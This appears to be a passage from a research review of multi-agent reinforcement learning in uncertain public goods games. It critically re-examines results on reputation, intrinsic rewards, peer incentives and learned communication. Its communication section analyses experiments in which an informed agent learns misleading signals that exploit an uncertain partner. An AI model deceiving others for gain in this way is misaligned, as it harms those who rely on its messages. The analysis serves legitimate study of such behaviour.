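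The same limit lets us test whether labels leak the judge's knowledge of f to the agents. Without steering agents, the rates at f = 0.5 and f = 1 differ by only 0.03, so the benefit of reputation alone shows no sign of a leak. The gap is 0.23 with 50 per cent steering agents and 0.33 with 70 per cent. The readings can't explain these larger gaps, and in the experiment as described, only the labels could.

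The published figures would be easier to explain if, contrary to the description, the steering agents ignored their readings and contributed to every good partner, as those of Anastassacos and colleagues did. If half of the labels also started out good, steering agents would contribute about half the time at f = 0.5, where labels never change. In the other three games, they would soon all be labelled good and contribute almost always. These rates roughly match the last column. However, the supplement repeats that steering agents respond to the perceived f, and it does not say which agents the averages cover, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

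If this guess is right, the steering agents may have taught the learners little. At f = 1.5, replacing half of a population that contributes 33 per cent of the time with agents that always contribute would raise the average to 0.67 even if no learner changed its behaviour. The published average is 0.64. Replacing 70 per cent would raise it to 0.80, compared with a published 0.76. Separate averages for learners and steering agents would show whether the learners' behaviour changed.

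### If the judge were uncertain too

The assumption that the judge always knows f is a strong one. In the example of the two delivery firms, the judge would be an outside body that knew the quality of the road data better than either firm did. Suppose instead that the judge had its own noisy reading, with σ = 2, and applied the norm only when that reading was at least 1.

At f = 1.5, this judge would overlook 40 per cent of offences. It would also overlook 40 per cent of attempts to make amends, so an agent with a bad label would keep it for longer. The two effects cancel because an agent that keeps its coins from a good partner has a 0.6 chance of losing its good label and, if it does, goes without it for 1/0.6 rounds on average. Its expected loss is therefore one round of contributions, the same as with a judge that knows f.

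The harm would come at f = 0.5, where the uncertain judge would apply the norm 40 per cent of the time and agents would lose their good reputations for declining to waste coins. The judge's errors would therefore mainly extend cooperation to games where it does damage, rather than destroy it.

This holds only while everyone sees the same label, even a wrong one. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* also assumes shared labels; the judge may assign the wrong label, but everyone then sees the same one. According to *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), stern judging with nearly perfect shared labels is stable in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, but a variant strategy can invade in some snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. The linear game with f between 1 and 2 is a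 prisoner's dilemma, so this weakness would matter only to agents that are unsure about the payoff formula as well as f.

### When observers disagree

Much more goes wrong if each observer keeps its own private list of labels. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about anyone who deals with it. If an agent keeps its coins from that recipient, one observer sees a justified refusal and the other sees free-riding. Let d be the share of cases in which two observers disagree, and E the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake in a new judgement. After that judgement, the share is

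$$d' = d\,(1-E) + (1-d)\,E$$

For any E above zero, repeated judgements move d towards one half, where two observers agree no more often than two coin flips. At the training study's error rate of one in a thousand per observer, E is about 0.002, and d gets halfway there in roughly 170 rounds of judgement.

*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a whole population. Under stern judging, the average opinion of each player settles at one half, whatever the error rates. In simulations with 100 players, observers who made fewer mistakes earned no more than those who made more. Agents have no reason to contribute if they are judged good half the time regardless of what they do.

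Other strict norms also fail. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) describes how Judging, a close relative of stern judging, splits a population into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the leading eight norms. Image scoring, which ignores the recipient's label, avoids the spread of disagreement but remains vulnerable to free-riders.

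The paper on individual differences separates two kinds of mistake. In a perception error, an observer mistakes a contribution for a refusal or the reverse. In an assessment error, the observer sees the move correctly but assigns the wrong label. Misreading f is a third kind of mistake, in which the observer sees the move correctly and follows the norm correctly, but for the wrong game.

With private labels, such misreadings could cause far more disagreement than random mistakes. At f = 1.5 and σ = 2, there is a 48 per cent chance that one of two observers reads f as at least 1 and applies the norm while the other reads it as less than 1 and keeps the old label. They then disagree whenever the agent's conduct called for a new label.

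Few experiments with learning agents have addressed this problem. Even in the experiments Anastassacos and colleagues ran without a central judge, each judgement produced one public label, and the game never changed. Chiva Gil plans to study learners that hear about each other through noisy, subjective or dishonest gossip.

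## Can changing what agents are rewarded for restore cooperation?

A reputation gives an agent a reason to contribute only if later partners act on it. A designer can instead change the reward that each agent learns from. In their training study, Orzan and colleagues used the self-play rewards of Anastassacos and colleagues. Under these rewards, an agent receives its actual payoff plus the payoff it would earn against a copy of itself.

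### A reward for playing against oneself

Let w be the weight on the imagined game and x the agent's reading of f. The agent's reward is then

$$R_i = (1-w)\,u_i(\text{actual moves},\, f) \;+\; w\,u_i(\text{own move against itself},\, x)$$

Orzan and colleagues set w to 0.9, so the actual payoff counts for only 10 per cent of the reward.

In the imagined game both players make the same move, so they get 4x each if they contribute and 4 each if they don't. Neither can free-ride. With exact readings, contributing instead of keeping has these effects:

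| True f | Change in actual payoff | Change in imagined payoff | Change in reward (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −2 | −2.1 |
| 1.0 | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | −1 | +2 | +1.7 |
| 3.5 | +3 | +10 | +9.3 |

Contributing raises the reward if f exceeds 2/(1 + w). This threshold falls from 2 when w = 0, the selfish case, to 1 when w = 1, the point at which contributions start to benefit the pair. With a weight of 0.9, it is 1.05. In a group of four copies, the same weight would lower the threshold from 4 to 1.08.

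The altered reward therefore gives the agent a different goal. In the linear game, this is exactly equivalent to making the agent value each of its partner's coins at 90 per cent of one of its own. At f = 1.5, an agent that cooperates pays 1 to give its partner 3, which changes its altered reward by −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, the figure in the table. Anastassacos and colleagues also interpret the weight as acting like a higher chance of meeting one's own kind, so that cooperators mostly benefit other cooperators. On either interpretation, the agent knows no more about f than before.

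### Intrinsic rewards under noise

With noise of σ = 2, intrinsic rewards raised cooperation in all four test games. The last two columns, which are new calculations, give the familiar benchmark for a selfish agent and the cooperation rates of an agent that maximises the altered reward perfectly.

| True f | No remedy | Intrinsic rewards | Selfish benchmark | Benchmark for the altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
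| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Average earnings rose from 8.0 to 11.8 coins per round at f = 3.5 and fell from 3.8 to 3.4 at f = 0.5. The intrinsic rewards changed the reading at which contributing became worthwhile. Orzan and colleagues instead attribute the higher cooperation to misreadings, since an agent in a competitive game sometimes gets a reading that suggests a cooperative one. But agents without intrinsic rewards got equally noisy readings and contributed far less.

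That reading is about 1.01 for an agent that maximises the altered reward, because the imagined game uses the reading as the true value of f. An agent that reads 3 imagines playing at f = 3, although its best estimate of f would be only about 2.2. The agent therefore ignores information it could use. An agent that cared about the pair's total and made the best estimate of f would always contribute at this noise level. Over the full range of training games, two agents that always contributed would earn 8.0 coins each per round. Two that maximised the altered reward would earn 7.2 each, and two rational selfish agents would earn 6.6 each.

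The trained agents ended up much closer to the selfish benchmark than to the benchmark for the altered reward. This is surprising, because the altered reward should be easy to learn. At a reading of 3.5, it makes contributing better by about 9, compared with half a coin for a selfish agent. Almost all of the 9 comes from an imagined payoff that depends only on the agent's own reading and move.

The results without noise are even more surprising. At f = 1.5, contributing increases the altered reward by 1.7 whatever the partner does, so nearly all agents should have learned to contribute. Yet the table-based Q-learners had an average cooperation rate of only 0.51, and the deep Q-networks did no better than the 0.78 they reached without intrinsic rewards.

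The formula itself may be responsible. As the paper defines it, the agent draws its imagined move afresh from its policy, so that move may differ from the one it has just made. If an agent that normally contributes tries keeping its coins, its imagined move is still to contribute, and it credits keeping with the payoff of mutual contribution. On average, the imagined payoff is then the same for both moves, and the threshold for contributing stays at 2.

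The 2021 experiments suggest the same thing. Anastassacos and colleagues report cooperation of about 0.5 at what they call the maximum level of introspection, and they attribute this to noise in the imagined payoff. If the imagined move had been the actual one, agents rewarded only for self-play should have cooperated fully. If the agents drew the imagined move separately, their reward would have carried no information about which move was better, and one would expect a rate near one half.

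Intrinsic rewards could still affect behaviour in that case. When an agent switches to contributing, its imagined payoffs rise at once, while its estimate of the payoff from keeping stays low until it tries keeping again. But this would be a side effect of slow learning, and the agent's goal would be as selfish as before. The published results don't show which version the researchers ran.

### Adding reputation and steering agents

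Orzan and colleagues say that reputation and intrinsic rewards have similar effects when each is used alone. The pattern is similar, but cooperation was 0.09 to 0.13 higher with intrinsic rewards in every game. Each difference is about three times its standard error.

The researchers then combined intrinsic rewards with public labels, and added steering agents in varying proportions. These are the cooperation rates under noise:

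| True f | 0% steering | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Without steering agents, combining labels with intrinsic rewards did little more than intrinsic rewards alone. Steering agents had raised wasteful contributions at f = 0.5 to 0.45 when agents had labels but no intrinsic rewards, but with both, wasteful contributions fell as the number of steering agents rose. Cooperation at f = 3.5 stayed high. On these figures, the combination comes closest to what one would want from agents in an uncertain game.

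Orzan and colleagues suggest that intrinsic rewards make agents pay less attention to the actual game, and therefore to the steering agents in it. They think this weakens the push towards cooperation at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5, which in turn reduces cooperation in the games with lower f. But with up to 70 per cent steering agents, cooperation at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5 was higher with intrinsic rewards than without them. So the weakening that is supposed to reduce cooperation at lower f is missing in most of the conditions where that reduction appears.

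A more basic difficulty is that the agents distinguished the games better than their noisy readings allow. With half the population steering, the published cooperation rates at f = 0.5 and f = 3.5 differ by 0.76, more than the 0.55 that the noise allows. As with reputation alone, the extra information would have to come from the labels, but the description of the experiment doesn't make clear how they supplied it.

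The results at 90 per cent also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 at f = 1. Nine agents following a fixed rule should behave much the same in every run, so these averages probably cover only the one remaining learner, which contributed almost always in some runs and rarely in others.

### Agents that like or dislike the common pot

The self-play reward makes an agent act as if it valued its partner's payoff. In their multi-objective study, Orzan and colleagues instead changed how much an agent values its own share of the pot. They wanted to model attitudes to risk, since they treat a contribution as a risky investment. An agent's utility there is

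$$u_i = \left(g_i^{\,\text{collective}}\right)^{\beta} + g_i^{\,\text{individual}}$$

where the first g is the agent's expected return from the pot and the second is the coins it expects to keep. The exponent β describes the agent. Orzan and colleagues call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and those with β above 1 risk-seeking. At β = 1 the utility is simply the number of coins.

The two-player game with four coins shows what the exponent does. If a partner contributes with probability q, an agent's expected share of the pot is 2f(1 + q) if it contributes and 2fq if it doesn't. Contributing is therefore better when

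$$\big[2f(1+q)\big]^{\beta} - \big[2fq\big]^{\beta} > 4$$

At f = 3.5, a player that maximizes its coins does best by contributing, but an agent with β = 0.5 prefers to keep its coins. If two such agents both contribute, each gets 14 coins from the pot, which have a utility of √14, or about 3.7. An agent that keeps its 4 coins while its partner contributes has a utility of √7 + 4, or about 6.6. If neither contributes, each has a utility of 4, which is still higher than if both had contributed.

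With β = 2, the reverse happens at f = 1.5. A lone contributor gets 3 coins from the pot, and 3² is 9, more than the 4 it gave up. It contributes whatever its partner does. At this f, contributing is the best reply to a contributor once β exceeds about 1.12, and the best reply to everyone above about 1.26. Between these values both players contributing and both keeping are equilibria. (In their text, Orzan and colleagues say that keeping is best here for every β up to 2, but their own table of best replies already shows contributing as best at 2.)

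The same thing can happen when contributions waste coins. At f = 0.5 and β = 3, two contributors get 2 coins each and a utility of 8, while an agent that keeps its coins against a contributor has a utility of 5. Mutual contribution is then an equilibrium, although it leaves both players with half the coins they started with. Mutual keeping is also an equilibrium at f = 0.5, however high β is. A lone contributor receives exactly 1 coin from the pot, and 1 to any power is 1, which is less than the 4 coins it gave up. This contradicts Orzan and colleagues' expectation that the mutual-keeping equilibrium disappears at high enough β.

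The exponent β is better understood as a taste for shared money over private money than as an attitude to risk. The agent faces no risk in these examples, since it knows f and its partner's move, yet β changes its decision. In the usual theory of risk, the curve applies to a person's total payoff, so even the most cautious person prefers a certain 14 coins to a certain 11. Here it applies only to coins from the pot. Orzan and colleagues also apply it to the average return rather than to each possible outcome, so two investments with the same average have the same utility however uncertain they are.

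Its strength also depends on the unit used to measure payoffs. If β is 2, making every payoff ten times larger multiplies the utility of kept coins by ten but the utility of the pot by a hundred.

The deep Q-learners again played ten rounds in groups of four, and they applied the exponent β to their total returns over those rounds. With β = 0.5, they learned to defect in every game, with or without noise, even at f = 6.5, where each would have earned 26 coins a round instead of 4 if all four had contributed. Cooperation rose sharply in every game when β was 2 or more, compared with β = 1.

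At f = 0.5 and β = 2, the agents settled on neither action. Orzan and colleagues say this is consistent with the game having two equilibria. A single round has only one, in which everyone keeps their coins, but when coins are totalled over ten rounds there is a second, in which everyone contributes. If all four agents contribute throughout, each gets 20 coins from the pot, for a utility of 20² = 400. An agent that kept its coins while the others contributed would get 15 from the pot and hold on to 40, for a utility of 15² + 40 = 265. Each agent therefore does better by contributing, although all four end up with 20 coins instead of the 40 they would have if everyone kept theirs.

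Orzan and colleagues also trained mixed populations, drawing each agent's β from a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, agents still defected at f = 0.5 and f = 1.5, but cooperation also broke down at f = 3.5 and f = 6.5. Small departures from β = 1 are enough to cause this breakdown. In a single round at f = 6.5, an agent with β = 0.85 prefers to keep its coins even if the other three contribute, and about 38 per cent of agents drawn from this distribution would have a lower β.

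Cooperation increased in all games as the researchers widened the distribution to standard deviations of 2 and 3. Wide distributions contain many agents with very high exponents, which contribute almost regardless of f. But at a standard deviation of 3, about 37 per cent of draws are negative. An agent with a negative exponent gets less utility the more it receives from the pot, so its exponent represents neither caution nor appetite for risk. The paper doesn't mention excluding such draws.

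Orzan and colleagues judge outcomes by the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best total utility the players could reach and their total utility in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that selfish play loses no utility. For β below 0.5, they find a ratio of 1 at every f, but they calculate it from the altered utilities. At f = 3, two such agents end up with 4 coins each when mutual contribution would have given them 12 each, yet the price of anarchy is still 1.

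### Agents that reward each other

A designer can also let the agents change each other's rewards during play, which researchers call peer incentivisation. Its weakness is that the incentive has to be the right size. In MATE, an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of fixed value, and cooperation is worthwhile only if a token is worth at least as much as the temptation it has to offset. At f = 1.5, a contributor whose partner keeps its coins gets 3 instead of 4, so a token has to be worth at least 1 coin. If all payoffs triple, the dilemma is the same, but a token has to be worth at least 3 coins, so 1-coin tokens no longer solve it.

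*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that needs no fixed amount. Each exchange has two steps.

- An agent whose outcome was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a request.
- Each neighbour answers with its own average reward minus the reward in the request. The requester adds the answer to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the same amount from its own.

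Suppose that at f = 1.5, one player repeatedly keeps its coins while the other contributes. The free-rider gets 7 and sends a request. The contributor has been averaging 3, so it answers 3 − 7 = −4. The free-rider's reward falls to 3 and the contributor's rises to 7, so they swap payoffs. When both players act alike, the difference is zero and their rewards stay the same. Contributing is now the dominant strategy because it earns 6 against a contributor and 7 against a free-rider, while keeping the coins earns 3 and 4.

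The incentive is a difference between rewards, so it triples when the rewards triple and stays the same when a constant is added to every payoff. In a short version of the paper, Altmann and colleagues distinguish this from the common practice of normalising returns during training. Normalisation also removes changes of scale, but it doesn't change the dilemma, and the learners still defect.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two grid-world games. In Coin, agents of different colours collect coins, and taking a coin of another agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. In Harvest, twelve agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The researchers ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the grid worlds, though MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest.

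DRIVE's performance hardly changed when the rewards were made to grow steadily to five times their original size, decay towards zero, or rise in steps. When the rewards oscillated while shrinking, its performance dipped whenever they came close to zero, because the payoffs were then almost identical, but it recovered afterwards. MATE got considerably worse under all four changes, except in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO, a method in which agents learn how much to reward each other, held up only in the four-player version of Coin.

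These experiments involve uncertainty about the scale of the rewards, whereas agents in the extended public goods game are unsure whether contributing helps at all. Altmann and colleagues prove their result for prisoner's dilemmas and assume that changes in the rewards preserve the order of the payoffs. Lowering f from 1.5 to 0.5 reverses part of that order, because players then do better if both keep their coins than if both contribute.

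Applying the DRIVE swap to the extended game makes contributing better by 2f coins whatever the partner does, at any f above zero. At f = 0.5, an agent that contributes earns 2 instead of 1 against a contributor, and 5 instead of 4 against a partner that keeps its coins. Both players therefore contribute and get 2 each, although without DRIVE they would have had 4 each. DRIVE solves the dilemma by ensuring that free-riding never earns an agent more, but it has no way to detect a game in which nobody should contribute.

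Surprisingly, a fixed token does better here. With MATE tokens worth 2 coins, contributing is dominant only when f is at least 1. At f = 0.5, it is still an equilibrium for both players to keep their coins, but it is also an equilibrium for both to contribute. The token's fixed size is a weakness when rewards change scale, but here it carries information about which contributions are worth making. This works only if the designer knows what a coin is worth.

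DRIVE also relies on agents following the procedure. In a pair, a free-rider that sends no request keeps its 7 coins and faces the original dilemma again. A neighbour gains an extra coin from the requester by understating its average by one coin. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that such false answers could undermine cooperation. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to punish a free-rider that sends requests, because the neighbour reporting the biggest disadvantage determines the penalty. A free-rider that sends no requests still avoids the penalty.

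### What the remedies are worth in coins

Remedies that change an agent's rewards can raise its cooperation rate while making everyone poorer, so it is worth measuring them by the coins they produce. Each contribution in the two-player game adds 4(f − 1) coins to the pair's total. If both agents contribute at rate p, each gains an average of 4(f − 1)p coins per round compared with what it would earn if neither ever contributed. The gains below are new calculations from the training study's cooperation rates, averaged over its four test games, and exclude steering agents.

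| Condition | Average cooperation rate | Gain per player |
|---|---|---|
| Exact readings, no remedy | 0.45 | 2.84 |
| Noisy readings, no remedy | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Noisy readings, reputation | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| Noisy readings, intrinsic rewards | 0.48 | 2.02 |
| Noisy readings, both remedies | 0.50 | 2.17 |

The maximum is 3, which agents would reach by always contributing at f = 1.5 and f = 3.5 and never at f = 0.5, whatever they did at f = 1.

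Agents with noisy readings and intrinsic rewards had a slightly higher cooperation rate than agents with exact readings, but they gained far fewer coins because many of their contributions came at f = 0.5 and f = 1. A contribution that destroys 2 coins raises the cooperation rate as much as one that creates 10, but it lowers the gain per player.

Noise reduced each agent's payoff by 1.8 coins per round. Reputation recovered about a third of that loss, and intrinsic rewards recovered just over half. Combining the two recovered slightly more than intrinsic rewards alone, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

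Nearly all of the improvement from intrinsic rewards came at f = 3.5, where contributing was already in each agent's own interest. Rational selfish agents with the same noisy readings would also have gained 2.02. So measured in coins, the altered reward only made up for the original learners' excessive caution, even though it should have made agents more generous.

Agents that followed a much simpler rule, ignoring their readings and always contributing, would gain 2.50, more than with any remedy in the table. The rates Orzan and colleagues published for steering agents would give a gain of 2.77 in the best case, but their stated steering rule can't produce those rates.

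The success of always contributing depends on the mix of games. Of the 12 coins available across the four test games, 10 come from the game at f = 3.5, and only one game penalizes contributions. If games at f = 0.5 were about two and a half times as common as each of the others, agents with intrinsic rewards would outperform agents that always contribute. The ranking of the two remedies depends less on the mix, since reputation would outperform intrinsic rewards only if games at f = 0.5 were nearly nine times as common as each of the others.

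## Does communication help uncertain agents, or does it invite deception?

Reputation and altered rewards change what an agent gains by contributing, but they don't improve its estimate of f. Messages could. If one delivery firm has surveyed the roads, its agent could tell the other firm's agent whether the traffic map is worth investing in. If both firms have only rough estimates, averaging the two would reduce the typical error by about 30 per cent. Either way, messages help only if the agents send honest ones and act on them.

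### When a message is worth believing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that such a message doesn't have to be true, so the sender can deceive.

How much cheap talk can reveal depends on how far the sender and the receiver want the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked this out in 1982 for a sender that knows a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a receiver that chooses an action y. The receiver wants y to equal θ, while the sender wants it to be higher than θ by a fixed amount b. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states their result, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of N intervals contains θ, and N must satisfy

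$$2b\,N(N-1) < 1$$

If b is 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, with a boundary at 0.3. The sender can credibly say "low" or "high" but nothing more precise, because it would have a reason to exaggerate if the receiver believed finer messages. If b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval and messages reveal nothing, an outcome known as babbling.

The public goods game leaves even less room for honest communication. Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher action when θ is higher, so its preferences reveal something about θ. In the two-player game, a partner's contribution brings the sender 2f coins, so the sender wants its partner to contribute whenever f is above 0. The partner should contribute only if f is above 2. Their interests align when f is above 2, but a sender at f = 0.5 benefits from sending the same message as a sender at f = 3.5. Messages therefore can't affect anyone's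 contribution in equilibrium among rational, selfish agents that play once, even if the sender has only a noisy reading of f.

### Learning signals that have no preset meaning

Learning agents start without this analysis or a shared vocabulary. In the 2023 workshop experiments, Orzan and colleagues gave each communicating agent two neural networks. The agent uses one to choose a symbol to send from a fixed set, based on its reading of f. It uses the other to decide whether to contribute, based on that reading and all the messages sent. The agent then updates both networks using the reward from the round.

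At first the symbols are random, so a receiver does best to ignore them, and a sender gains nothing by making them informative. A 2020 survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describes negative results for plain cheap talk among self-interested learners. To help their agents past this initial stage, Orzan and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, both proposed by Tom Eccles and colleagues in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

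- The signalling term rewards a sender for using a variety of symbols overall while keeping its choice fairly predictable for any given reading.
- The listening term rewards a receiver if its probability of contributing after the actual messages differs from what it would be after an empty message.

Neither term depends on how many coins the agents earn.

Meaning can also develop without such help. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) showed this for a Q-learning sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The receiver always makes the best guess it can from the sender's current habits. If the sender happens to use one symbol slightly more often for high numbers, the receiver responds to that symbol with a slightly higher guess. This benefits the sender when the number is high, so it uses the symbol for high numbers more often. In 1,000 simulations with shared interests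 and 21 possible numbers, senders that started with meaningless symbols always reached at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit.

When the sender wanted higher guesses than the receiver did, the symbols never settled into fixed meanings. The sender kept switching to symbols for higher numbers, the receiver discounted them, and abandoned symbols returned with new meanings. Both still did better on average than in the best equilibrium allowed by Crawford and Sobel's theory. This result depends on the receiver adapting faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative if the receiver adapts more slowly. In the workshop experiments, both learned by the same method at the same time.

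### When both agents are equally unsure

Orzan and colleagues reach the same two main conclusions in the 2025 journal version as in the workshop paper: communication helps groups whose members are equally uncertain, and informed agents use it to exploit uncertain ones. The rates below are from the workshop paper.

In the equal case, both agents had readings with σ = 0.5 and both could send messages. The last two columns show new calculations for rational selfish agents, one where each agent uses only its own reading and one where they share readings honestly.

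| True f | No messages | Messages | Messages and noise model | Rational, own reading | Rational, shared readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At f = 1.5, messages raised cooperation from 0.20 to 0.54. It reached 0.65 when the agents also had the Gaussian mixture model, which turns a reading into probabilities for the possible games. Better information about f could explain the rise from 0.76 to 0.92 at f = 2.5, but it can't explain the much larger rise at 1.5, which Orzan and colleagues describe as overcoming uncertainty. Selfish agents that knew more about f would contribute less at 1.5, because they would mistake it for a profitable game less often.

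Messages also raised cooperation at f = 1.5 from 0.02 to 0.32 when both agents knew f exactly, so part of the effect must come from something other than sharing information about f. Noise may add to the effect because an agent that can't tell f = 1.5 from f = 2.5 loses nothing on average by contributing in both games. It loses one coin at 1.5 and gains one at 2.5.

Whatever the cause, messages combined with the noise model gained each agent 0.42 coins per round over the four games, while messages alone gained only 0.05.

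### When one agent knows the game

In the unequal case, one agent knew f exactly and the other saw noisy readings of it (σ = 2). Only the informed agent could send messages.

| True f | Informed, no messages | Informed, messages | Uncertain, no messages | Uncertain, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
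| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

For example, at f = 0.5, the informed agent might keep its own coins while its message leads the uncertain agent to contribute four. Those four coins shrink to two, and each agent gets one, which leaves the informed agent with 5 coins and the uncertain agent with 1. Both would have had 4 if the uncertain agent had kept its coins, so the message gains the informed agent one coin and loses the uncertain agent three.

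At f = 1.5, the same behaviour gives the informed agent 7 coins and the uncertain agent 3. The uncertain agent loses one coin and its partner gains three, so the pair gains two coins overall even though one of them has been exploited.

Across all four games, the published rates imply that messages raised the informed agent's average payoff from 7.5 to 8.7 coins per round and lowered the uncertain agent's from 7.5 to 6.9.

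Orzan and colleagues write that communication helps the uncertain agent recover the best strategy in the cooperative games, where it contributed 97 per cent of the time. But it contributed almost as often in the other two games. With communication, the agent no longer distinguished between games, which it had done reasonably well from its own readings alone.

### Do the messages mean anything?

Orzan and colleagues used two measures to test whether agents were really communicating. Both are based on mutual information, which is zero if two things vary independently. *Speaker consistency* is the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions. *Instantaneous coordination* is the mutual information between one agent's messages and another's actions. If an agent contributed half the time, and always sent one symbol when it contributed and another when it kept its coins, its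 speaker consistency would be one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

In the equal case, the researchers take speaker consistency as a sign that both agents' messages were reliable. In the unequal case, the informed agent's speaker consistency was low, but instantaneous coordination was higher than in the other conditions. The researchers conclude that the uncertain agent was listening to messages that did not match what the informed agent did.

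The informed agent mostly contributed when f was above 2 and kept its coins when f was below 2, so its actions were a good guide to what its partner needed to know. Low consistency between its messages and its actions therefore suggests that the messages also carried little information about whether f was above or below 2. "Deception" may be too specific a word for the end of training, because a symbol that the sender uses in every game no longer has a meaning to falsify, even though the receiver still responds to it as if it were good news.

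Neither measure detects truthfulness directly. An agent that always did the opposite of what its symbols once meant would be perfectly consistent. An agent that sent the same symbol every time would score zero even if its partner obeyed. By the end, the uncertain agent's actions varied so little that instantaneous coordination could not exceed about 0.23 bits.

### Why did the uncertain agent keep contributing?

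Suppose the informed agent happens to send a particular symbol more often when f is high early in training. The uncertain agent then earns more by contributing when it sees that symbol, so it learns to do so. The informed agent then learns that sending the symbol brings it coins in every game, and starts to send it at f = 0.5 and f = 1.5 as well.

The uncertain agent doesn't learn from its losses because, over these four games, always contributing earns it as much as never contributing would. It gives up only the benefit of using its own reading, which is worth about 0.46 coins per round to a rational agent at this noise level. If low-f games were more common, contributing after every message would lose coins on average, and the false signal might not last. The workshop experiments used only one mix of games for each group size, so they can't test this.

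This explanation assumes unscaled rewards. With the scaling that the workshop paper describes, always contributing is worse than never contributing, so the uncertain agent's persistence is harder to explain by payoffs alone.

The listening term may also have played a part. It compares an agent's behaviour after real messages with its behaviour after an empty message, which it never receives in these games. An agent can get the highest possible score without distinguishing between symbols if it contributes after every real message but would keep its coins after an empty one. The uncertain agent behaved much like this. The paper reports no runs without the listening term, which would show whether it mattered.

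### How much the noise model protects

With the noise model, the uncertain agent contributed much less often after messages than it did without the model. Its rates were 0.47, 0.64, 0.77 and 0.85, at most 0.11 above its rates without messages. Messages cost it about 0.1 coins per round, down from 0.7.

Orzan and colleagues suggest that modelling the noise gives the agent additional information. The model adds nothing to the readings, but it may keep the agent from relying entirely on messages by making the readings easier to use. As Grossi and colleagues note in their slides, modelling the noise helps the agent resist deception but doesn't recover enough information. With an honest partner, the agent could have contributed in the two games where contributing is worthwhile and in no others.

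In groups of three, this protection disappeared. With one informed agent and two uncertain ones, messages raised the uncertain agents' cooperation at f = 0.5 from 0.32 to 0.54 without the model, and from 0.33 to 0.77 with it. The other three-player results also suggest that the channel itself disrupted learning:

| True f | All certain, no messages | All certain, messages | All uncertain with model, no messages | All uncertain with model, messages |
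|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

When all three agents knew f, they had nothing to learn about it from each other, yet messages lowered cooperation from 0.95 to 0.33 at f = 3.5, where contributing is best for everyone. As a result, each agent earned about 2.5 fewer coins per round on average. The paper's text nevertheless states that these groups behaved exactly like the pairs in which both agents knew f, which kept contributing in the cooperative games.

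The uncertain groups with the noise model were close to the rational benchmark (σ = 1) without messages, but with messages they contributed at nearly the same rate in every game. The gains in the middle games were only slightly larger than the losses in the others, and average earnings hardly changed, although the paper calls the result a considerable improvement in cooperation.

### People facing the same temptation

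Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, ran a very similar game with students. Groups of three played ten rounds in which f was equally likely to be 3.3 or 0. Each player privately saw a signal that was right 80 per cent of the time, sent the others a "high" or "low" message, and then decided whether to contribute. A selfish player should not contribute based on one high signal alone, but should if all three signals are high and everyone reports honestly.

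Cox and Stoddard prove that selfish players can't reach that outcome because, much as in the two-player game, everyone would send "high" messages if those messages encouraged contributions. Yet players told the truth in 98 per cent of their messages after a high signal and 89 per cent after a low one. Most decisions followed the majority of the three pieces of information, and communication improved decisions when a player's own signal was wrong.

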